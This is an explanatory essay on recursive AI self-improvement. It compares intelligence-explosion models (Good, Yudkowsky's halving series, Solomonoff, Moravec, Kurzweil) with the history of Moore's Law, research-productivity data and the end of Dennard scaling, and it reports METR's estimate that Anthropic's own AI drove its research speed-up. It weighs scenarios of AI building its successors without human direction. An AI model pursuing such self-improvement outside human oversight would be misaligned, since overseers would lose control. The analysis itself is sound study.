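# Recursive Intelligence Growth, Moore's Law and the Historical Record

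## What does it mean to say that intelligence growth is recursive?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build the next. Some researchers expect this process to produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in machine intelligence. The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

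The reasoning is fairly strong for one generation. If people built the machine, and the machine is better than people at building machines, then it should be able to build something better than itself, provided that anything better is possible. The reasoning is weaker for later generations, because the argument doesn't establish how large the gains will be. Suppose the machine's successor scores 10 points higher on some scale of intelligence, the next one 5 points higher than that, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine would build a better one, forever, but the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

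The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the whole dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself.

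People also disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the word "recursive" applies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, in the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that AI had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. On Ord's definition, the process has already begun in a small way. He lists AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems. His definition also covers cases where the gains soon stop, so calling growth recursive does not imply that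 an explosion will follow.

### A trend, a cause and a history

People in this debate often make three claims together: that AI capability grows exponentially, as computing did; that it does so because intelligence helps to produce more intelligence; and that human history shows the same pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made all three in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this to positive feedback, in which the methods produced by one stage of progress help to create the next. He also extended the same curve back through the wheel and fire to the first living cells.

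Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. There is plenty of evidence for the trend. The usual measure in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR maintains the best-known chart of time horizons, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* is one of many articles that compare it to Moore's Law. Anthropic reported that the time horizon's doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about four.

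A trend can steepen for reasons other than a feedback loop, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in 2024. It also notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A new training method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped invent it, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that AI contributed.

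METR's study of Anthropic shows that whether AI progress is speeding up is a separate question from whether AI is causing the speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. They estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An important part of the evidence was a plot of test scores for every model the company had built. They also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. For this second estimate, they had to rule out more computing power as the explanation and judge whether hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have sustained the speed-up for so long. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders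 can check the estimate of the speed-up more easily than the estimate of its cause.

The historical claim is also separate. Human progress might have sped up because there were more people, without individuals becoming any more intelligent. And AI could improve itself explosively even if nothing in human history ever has.

### What Moore observed

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he first drew the trend line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law.

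Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, but it also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at some particular number of components. In 1965 that number was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would take the number to 65,000 by 1975.

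Ten years later he revised the rate. By 1975 the most complex chips held about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the causes of that increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Together these give a factor of about 640, leaving about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Very little of that waste remained, and Moore thought cleverness could supply at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. The memory technology on which he had based the forecast failed, as Ethan Mollick (2006) recounts in a history of the law, and the doubling time lengthened to two years almost at once.

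Mollick regards Moore's Law as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. In a later popular version, chip performance doubles every 18 months. He also describes Moore's Law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies turned the forecast into a production target and then took their success as proof of the law.

None of these versions includes a cause. Moore's breakdown shows where the extra components came from and why one source would run out, but not why engineers kept finding ways to make circuit lines finer. The same straight line would appear if research budgets had risen steadily, if faster computers had helped to design faster chips, or if every firm had aimed at the same target. Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that economists and sociologists had studied the effects of the pattern but hardly its causes. A comparison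 between AI and Moore's Law therefore compares only rates, and it provides no evidence about recursion until someone establishes what drove the improvement in chips.

### Five kinds of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a given period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. The table shows five quantities that all start at 1.

| Growth | Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
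|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | double each period | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 … | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 ÷ (6 − periods elapsed) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
| S-curve | nearly doubles at first, ceiling of 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

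Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, here 100% per period, and so a constant doubling time. In super-exponential growth, the rate keeps rising and the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic row takes three periods to double from 1 to 2, one and a half more to reach 4, and another three quarters of a period to reach 8, so infinitely many doublings occur before period 6. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used such a series in 1985 to model AI that speeds up its own hardware. The hyperbolic row still trails all the others for the first four periods. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off.

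Growth can accelerate in absolute terms or in percentage terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because each step is bigger than the one before but the percentage growth rate stays the same. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes these two senses in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He calculates that something growing by 2% a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while something that doubles every two years, as under Moore's Law, needs 20. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have something much faster in mind. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

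### What a feedback loop can produce

A savings account grows recursively because the interest is added to the balance and then earns interest itself. At 5% a year, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year and more than $6,000 in the hundredth. But a larger balance does not earn a higher rate, so the balance always takes about 14 years to double and its growth never becomes explosive.

When an AI system works on its successor, growth can follow any row of the table. Suppose a system twice as capable does twice as much research. If each unit of research always adds the same amount of capability, growth is exponential. If the amount added is inversely proportional to capability, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If each unit adds more as systems improve, growth is super-exponential and perhaps hyperbolic. If the technology has a ceiling, growth eventually levels off into an S-curve, whatever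 its early shape. Ord obtains the same range of outcomes from a single equation by changing how strongly the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached.

Yudkowsky, who thinks an explosion likely, grants that the loop can die out or grow, and he illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons per old one, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. When Enrico Fermi started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the reaction had reached the same k without needing the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth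 therefore depends on the length of each cycle as much as on the amount it adds.

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI. In a "fizzle", each gain in ability takes exponentially more effort than the last, so even millions of artificial geniuses get little more done than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the economy's growth rate. In an explosion, a system uses its gains to make further gains in short cycles and far outpaces human research. Growth well short of an explosion could still be very disruptive. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

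Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how strong the feedback is, and that depends on whether the abilities that improve are the ones AI research needs. Eryk Salvaggio doubts that they are in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and that these gains may not carry over to choosing a hypothesis or noticing that an approach has failed.

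Recursive growth also depends on what resists the feedback. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. Delays elsewhere in the process can also slow the feedback. When Anthropic's engineers began to produce far more code with AI, human review became the new bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

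The last question is whether growth rates have really risen in the past, since an explosion requires a rising growth rate, not just a constant one. Even clear evidence that they have would leave room for doubt, because a past rise may not continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time a hyperbola described it well. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which population became infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

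## How does the argument get from Moore's Law to runaway growth?

Moore's Law describes a constant growth rate, but runaway growth requires a rising one. The argument is that the rate would rise if AIs replaced human engineers in chip research. Better chips don't make human engineers think faster, but AI researchers running on those chips would think faster with each new generation of hardware, so each generation would arrive sooner than the one before.

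*Staring into the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gives a numerical example. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AI systems of human ability then take over. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the two years' worth of thinking needed for the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months.

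| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers | Thinking time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3rd | 4× | 2 years | 6 months |
| 4th | 8× | 2 years | 3 months |
| 10th | 512× | 2 years | 34 hours |
| 20th | 524,288× | 2 years | 2 minutes |

The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 calendar years, because each one uses half of the remaining time. This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians call the point where it reaches infinity a singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used the word more loosely in 1993 to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought nobody could predict the future.

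The four-year total depends on the researchers waiting for a full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they upgraded continuously, the projection would reach infinity after about 2.9 years. Yudkowsky called the projection "fairly pessimistic" because it includes gains in speed but not in the quality of thought.

### What the series takes for granted

The sum is correct, so any mistake has to be in the premises. The most important premise is that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the researchers still double in speed each time, so each interval is three quarters of the one before, and speed becomes infinite after 8 years instead of 4. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and computers go on doubling in speed every two years,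 as they did under Moore's Law. If each doubling needs more than twice as much, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

The series also treats all research as thinking. Chip designers have to run experiments, build prototypes and wait for factories, and faster thinking doesn't speed up these steps. If they took one month in every cycle, the doubling time could never fall below a month. Computers would still become about 4,000 times faster each year, but at a steady exponential rate.

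The AI researchers must also be able to do the whole job. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that a doubling would always take at least about ten weeks.

Finally, physics must allow the doublings to continue. This premise is false if taken literally, but the argument can work without it. If some physical limit stopped the process after 20 doublings, computers would still be a million times faster, and 17 of the 20 doublings would have happened within six months.

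### Solomonoff's growing workforce

In Yudkowsky's argument the researchers get faster, but the loop also works if their number grows. Solomonoff (1985) had built a model of this kind eleven years earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He reasoned that training the first machine with human-level ability in science would be very expensive, but that copying what it had learned into a second machine would cost very little. Once such machines existed, more money could therefore add computer scientists in the form of machines.

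His model has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was roughly the rate he saw in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Combining the equations gives

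d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the square, doubling a large community roughly quadruples the speed at which it grows, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, this takes 4.6 years. It takes 11.1 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing soon matters more than the budget.

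Solomonoff also estimated when this might begin. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the field, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut that to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would correspond to *R* = 0.1 and put the infinity at about 2036. These dates depended on somebody finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years.

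He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before it. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his model, most of that growth comes very late. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double, is ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity, and reaches a hundred times only about six weeks before it. His forecast therefore depends on the equations staying valid until shortly before the point where they must fail.

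### How little feedback is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how strong the feedback has to be. He let *W* be the world's knowledge and *V* the speed of its computers, and assumed at first that each new unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that *V* = e^*W*. Independent inventions do combine this way. If a better algorithm halves the computation a task needs and a better circuit doubles a chip's speed, the task runs four times as fast.

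When a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, these assumptions produce an ordinary Moore's Law. When computers add to it at a rate proportional to their own speed, *V* becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people keep working steadily and computers gradually overtake them:

d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*

In the mixed case, computing speed follows Moore's Law closely for a long time and then bends upward to infinity.

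Moravec soon decided that *V* = e^*W* was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. So he tried weaker assumptions to see when the infinity would disappear. To his surprise, it remained even with *V* = *W*², which holds if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared with *V* = *W*, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

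This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's series. If *V* = *W*², each doubling of speed needs about 1.4 times as much new knowledge as the last. If *V* = *W*, each doubling needs twice as much, and the faster computers only just keep up.

Moravec (2003) generalized the result in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If a quantity *x* grows at the rate *x*^*p*, it reaches infinity at a finite date whenever *p* is even slightly above 1. That date can be very distant, though. If *x* starts out growing at the pace of Moore's Law, with a doubling time of two years, it reaches infinity after about 3 years if *p* is 2, 29 years if *p* is 1.1, and nearly 290 years if *p* is 1.01. Moravec also found that growth can be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. If *x* grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it follows a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially.

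Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that almost any model in which growth feeds on itself with increasing returns produces explosive growth, so its appearance in many models is unsurprising. He thinks the important question is whether models that correspond closely to reality also produce it.

Recent economic models still rely on a step that Ord credits to Solomonoff and Moravec, which is to count AI labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. Many of these models base the feedback loop on better software instead of better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which ordinary improvements to AI software help produce further improvements. A software loop avoids the wait for chip factories, but it still needs computers to run experiments.

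### The 1998 dispute

None of these equations shows that real research has enough feedback. The economist Robin Hanson made this complaint in September 1998, during a debate he had organised about Vinge's singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. The discussion then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, for people with high hopes for future technology.

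Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called Yudkowsky's passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He took it to mean that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the computing power working on the problem, and he asked whose computing power counted. If all of humanity's counted, including brains, hardware should have been improving for as long as the population had been growing. It hadn't improved at all for most of that time, though Hanson granted that the rate had kept pace with population since 1930. If only the people and machines in hardware research counted, the rate should have risen in proportion to their number. Hanson believed it had not done so over the previous half-century, but he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year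 would double the rate of improvement.

His objection weakens Solomonoff's version more than Yudkowsky's, because a thousand extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, while one team thinking a thousand times faster avoids that problem. But if the rate stayed flat because each doubling needed more research than the last, faster researchers would face the same difficulty.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disputed the starting point of the series, which was Yudkowsky's description of the two-year doubling time as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Sullivan (1998) replied that engineers already used each chip to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not have built current chips without the previous ones. In his view, the loop was already running and had produced exponential growth. He agreed that computers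 would take over more of the work, but did not see why the result should be explosive.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage illustrated positive feedback and that "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. Yudkowsky (1998), in a post also headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, instead defended the reasoning as a "least-case argument". It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed, so he expected the real process to be faster.

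Hanson did not accept this, because a scenario can serve as a lower bound only if all its errors make it too slow, and he thought this one might be far too fast in other respects. Hanson (1998), in his rejoinder under the same heading, asked Yudkowsky to answer the criticisms before using the scenario as a lower bound. Yudkowsky (1998) declined to supply equations, writing in a second reply under that heading that such equations had never predicted the course of the human race and that it would be dishonest to dress up his rough models in mathematics.

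Hanson was right about the logic. The series omits gains in intelligence, which would speed it up, as well as harder problems and factory delays, which would slow it down, and nobody in the exchange showed which effect was larger. Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument. He writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

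### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil also expected accelerating growth, but he started from the historical record of computing. He regarded Moore's Law as an S-curve that would level off by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. In his account, integrated circuits were the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each earlier technology had improved quickly until it neared its limits, and then the next had taken over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that such successions turn a series of S-curves into continuing exponential growth, and that the rate of this growth also rises.

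Moore's Law holds only if a new technology is ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil expected positive feedback to supply one. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he observed that engineers had designed the first computers on paper, while computers now worked out many details of their own successors. Solomonoff had noticed the same succession of technologies but was more cautious. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

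Kurzweil's equations resemble Moravec's but have weaker feedback. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives an ordinary exponential. To match his finding that doubling times had shrunk during the twentieth century, Kurzweil also assumed that spending on computers grows exponentially on its own. The result is a double exponential, which rises much more gently than Yudkowsky's halving series. In the curve Kurzweil fitted to the century's machines, the growth rate increases only 3.4-fold every hundred years. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, and would reach about four months in 2100, whereas Yudkowsky's series gets below four months with its fourth doubling.

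Sandberg questions the extra term in Kurzweil's model, which makes spending on computers grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge. If better technology makes the economy richer, it should also increase the money available for computers. Adding that link strengthens the feedback enough that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's finite result therefore depends on leaving out a link that we would expect from his own account of progress.

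Kurzweil had reasons for wanting a finite result. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify on theoretical grounds an exponent above 1 for the growth of knowledge. His example was the internet, whose value to each user rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value for *n* users is then *n* log *n*, and feedback of this kind produces a double exponential, which never reaches infinity in finite time. He also found infinite information too unlikely to accept.

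Four years after his essay, Kurzweil (2005) added a physical argument. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, a vast but finite number. He kept the word "singularity" because growth so fast would look like a sudden break to people living through it.

### Felten's objection

In a 2018 series of posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that if fast exponential growth in computing were enough to transform the world, it should have done so already. Using the popular 18-month version of Moore's Law, he counted about 33 doublings in fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold improvement. He wrote that this had been "a big deal" but had not fundamentally changed human existence. People value computing power for what they can turn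 it into, such as better health, and each further doubling seems to produce less of these benefits.

The usual reply is that people were still doing the research, so fifty years of Moore's Law can't show what happens once machines do it. Hanson and Hal Finney discussed this argument in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson pointed out that processors had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, computing power growing at its then-current rate would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

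Moravec's mixed equation shows that Finney's answer can work well. In that equation, computers speed up progress only in proportion to their share of the research. With a starting doubling time of two years, growth is just 1% faster than Moore's Law 13 years before the equation reaches infinity, and 10% faster 7 years before. Decades of steady growth are therefore equally compatible with a later explosion and with none, so Finney's reply weakens Felten's evidence against an explosion but provides no evidence for one.

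Felten also argued that faster-than-exponential growth hardly ever occurs. In a comment on the first post, CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. He agreed that growth rates could not keep rising indefinitely, but thought most people would call an increase to 10% or 100% a year a singularity.

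Another part of Felten's case applies even if AI does all the research. He suspected that designing better machines might be like playing chess, where exponential growth in computing power and in the quality of algorithms had brought only a linear rise in playing strength. If a machine's rate of self-improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the one before. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, though he did not claim to know it. He thought that anyone predicting an explosion had to show why machine design would not work this way.

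## Was Moore's Law itself a recursive process?

Moore's Law was recursive in a loose sense. As Damien Sullivan pointed out in 1998, engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so part of the loop that Yudkowsky imagined already existed. Yet the doubling time never shrank, even though faster chips should have made each doubling come sooner than the last. The likely explanation is that chip research got harder faster than computers made it easier, and that the industry made up the difference by doing far more research.

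### How chips helped to make chips

Nobody could lay out a modern processor by hand. The largest of Intel's Core i7 chips had over two billion transistors when Yudkowsky wrote about them in 2013. Engineers describe a chip in code, and software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Engineers also test a simulated version of the chip before it is made. According to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026), thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of hours of computing a year to run millions of such tests. Chip makers also use computers to develop and run the manufacturing process.

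It is less clear how much this sped things up. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with sealed computers from 2018 that revealed nothing about how they worked. He guessed that a doubling time of 18 months would become about 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. He thought computing power was not the bottleneck, since Intel probably spent much less on it than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

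A reader called GenericThinker replied that nobody could simulate a current chip on 1998 hardware, and that better simulations had made the latest manufacturing advances possible. GenericThinker gave no figures, and neither did Yudkowsky, who answered that Intel would link many old machines together and pay a little more. He conceded, though, that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle.

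They could both be right, because computers can be indispensable to progress without making it any faster. Suppose the next chip has twice as many transistors and therefore takes twice as much computation to simulate. If the engineers' computers are also twice as fast, the simulation takes as long as the last one did. On their old computers, it would take twice as long.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

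In 1998 Hanson had suspected that chips were not improving in proportion to the number of people working on them, but he couldn't find the data. Four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, eventually provided it. They treated growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity here means the percentage improvement per unit of research effort. For the growth rate, Bloom and colleagues used the two-year doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled people that the money could have hired,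 although companies spent some of it on equipment and materials.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate stayed roughly the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. That is a fall of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

| | 1971 | 2014 | 2014 if productivity had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 18 | 18 |
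| Growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% | 35% |
| Growth rate per year | 35% | 35% | 630% |
| Doubling time | 2 years | 2 years | 6 weeks |

The last column shows what would have happened if a researcher in 2014 had improved chips by the same percentage as a researcher in 1971. The productivity figures already include any help researchers got from computers. Computers may have made each researcher much more effective, but the work got harder by more than that.

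The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the fall was eightfold. A broader count made it 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so most of that figure reflects its own growth. The blog Nintil left out every company that designs chips and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the industry's equipment suppliers. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, which is faster per year than Bloom and colleagues' main estimate. TSMC was also a young company in 1995, so this figure probably overstates the trend too.

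Some of the fall in research productivity may reflect duplicated work. If doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many new ideas, chips could seem harder to improve than they are. Bloom and colleagues also ran the calculation assuming that output rises with effort to the power of ¾. On that assumption, the 18-fold rise in effort counts as only about a ninefold rise, and productivity fell about ninefold.

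Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Measured by density added instead of percentage improvement, researchers in 2014 were more than 100,000 times as productive as those in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the percentage measure is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion, which requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

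### Money, practice and a target

Rising research effort explains how the doublings continued, but not why effort rose at about the rate needed to keep them regular. One possible explanation is that the industry learned by making chips. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aeroplanes falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Applied to chips, Wright's law would be a feedback loop of its own, since cheaper chips sell in larger numbers and manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply as they produce more.

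In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law and five other formulas on 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and a generalized Moore's Law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did nearly as well.

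The two were hard to separate because production also grew exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production doubles every year and cost falls by 20% a year, then cost also falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and no one can tell from the data whether practice or the passage of time was responsible. More generally, if cost falls as e^(−*mt*) and cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to production^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that Wright's law can outperform the time trend only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal. In practice that growth is fairly smooth, because one good or bad year has little effect on a total built up over many years.

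Nagy and colleagues also found that computing was unusual only in how fast it improved. Many technologies get cheaper exponentially, including beer production. Better beer doesn't help anyone invent better ways of brewing, so an exponential trend is weak evidence that a technology is improving itself.

Mollick offers another explanation, that the industry turned the forecast into a target. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software at the same time, and for years a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, set out what companies should aim for and when. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected. That could produce a smooth trend even if some doublings were much harder than others. It could also solve the puzzle about feedback, because a company already on schedule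 could use better computers to save money instead of moving faster. Yudkowsky didn't know how to check this without records of Intel's decisions.

The target clearly didn't control everything. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examines the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made in each year between 1959 and 2013, and finds six waves of progress. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The doubling time for density also lengthened, from 17 months before about 1973 to 33 months afterwards. Transistors per chip doubled faster than density because chips were also getting bigger, but their doubling time still rose from 14 months to 25. Since 2000, miniaturization has slowed further and fallen behind the roadmap.

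Burg and Ausubel note that each new wave needed a larger investment, and suggest that the waves may have multiplied the market for chips. Better chips brought in money for more research, so some of the 18-fold rise in research effort was probably a result of earlier progress. Progress fed back into research through the industry's revenue as well as its engineers' tools, but the doubling time still didn't shrink.

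### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion. If both shrink by 30%, the transistor takes up half the area, switches about 40% faster and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, all running faster, without getting hotter.

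This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer keep reducing the voltage. Without further reductions, running the smaller transistors ever faster would have overheated the chip. Yudkowsky gives 2004 as the date of the break in the trend for serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out one step after another. Chip makers kept adding transistors but used them to build more parallel processor cores.

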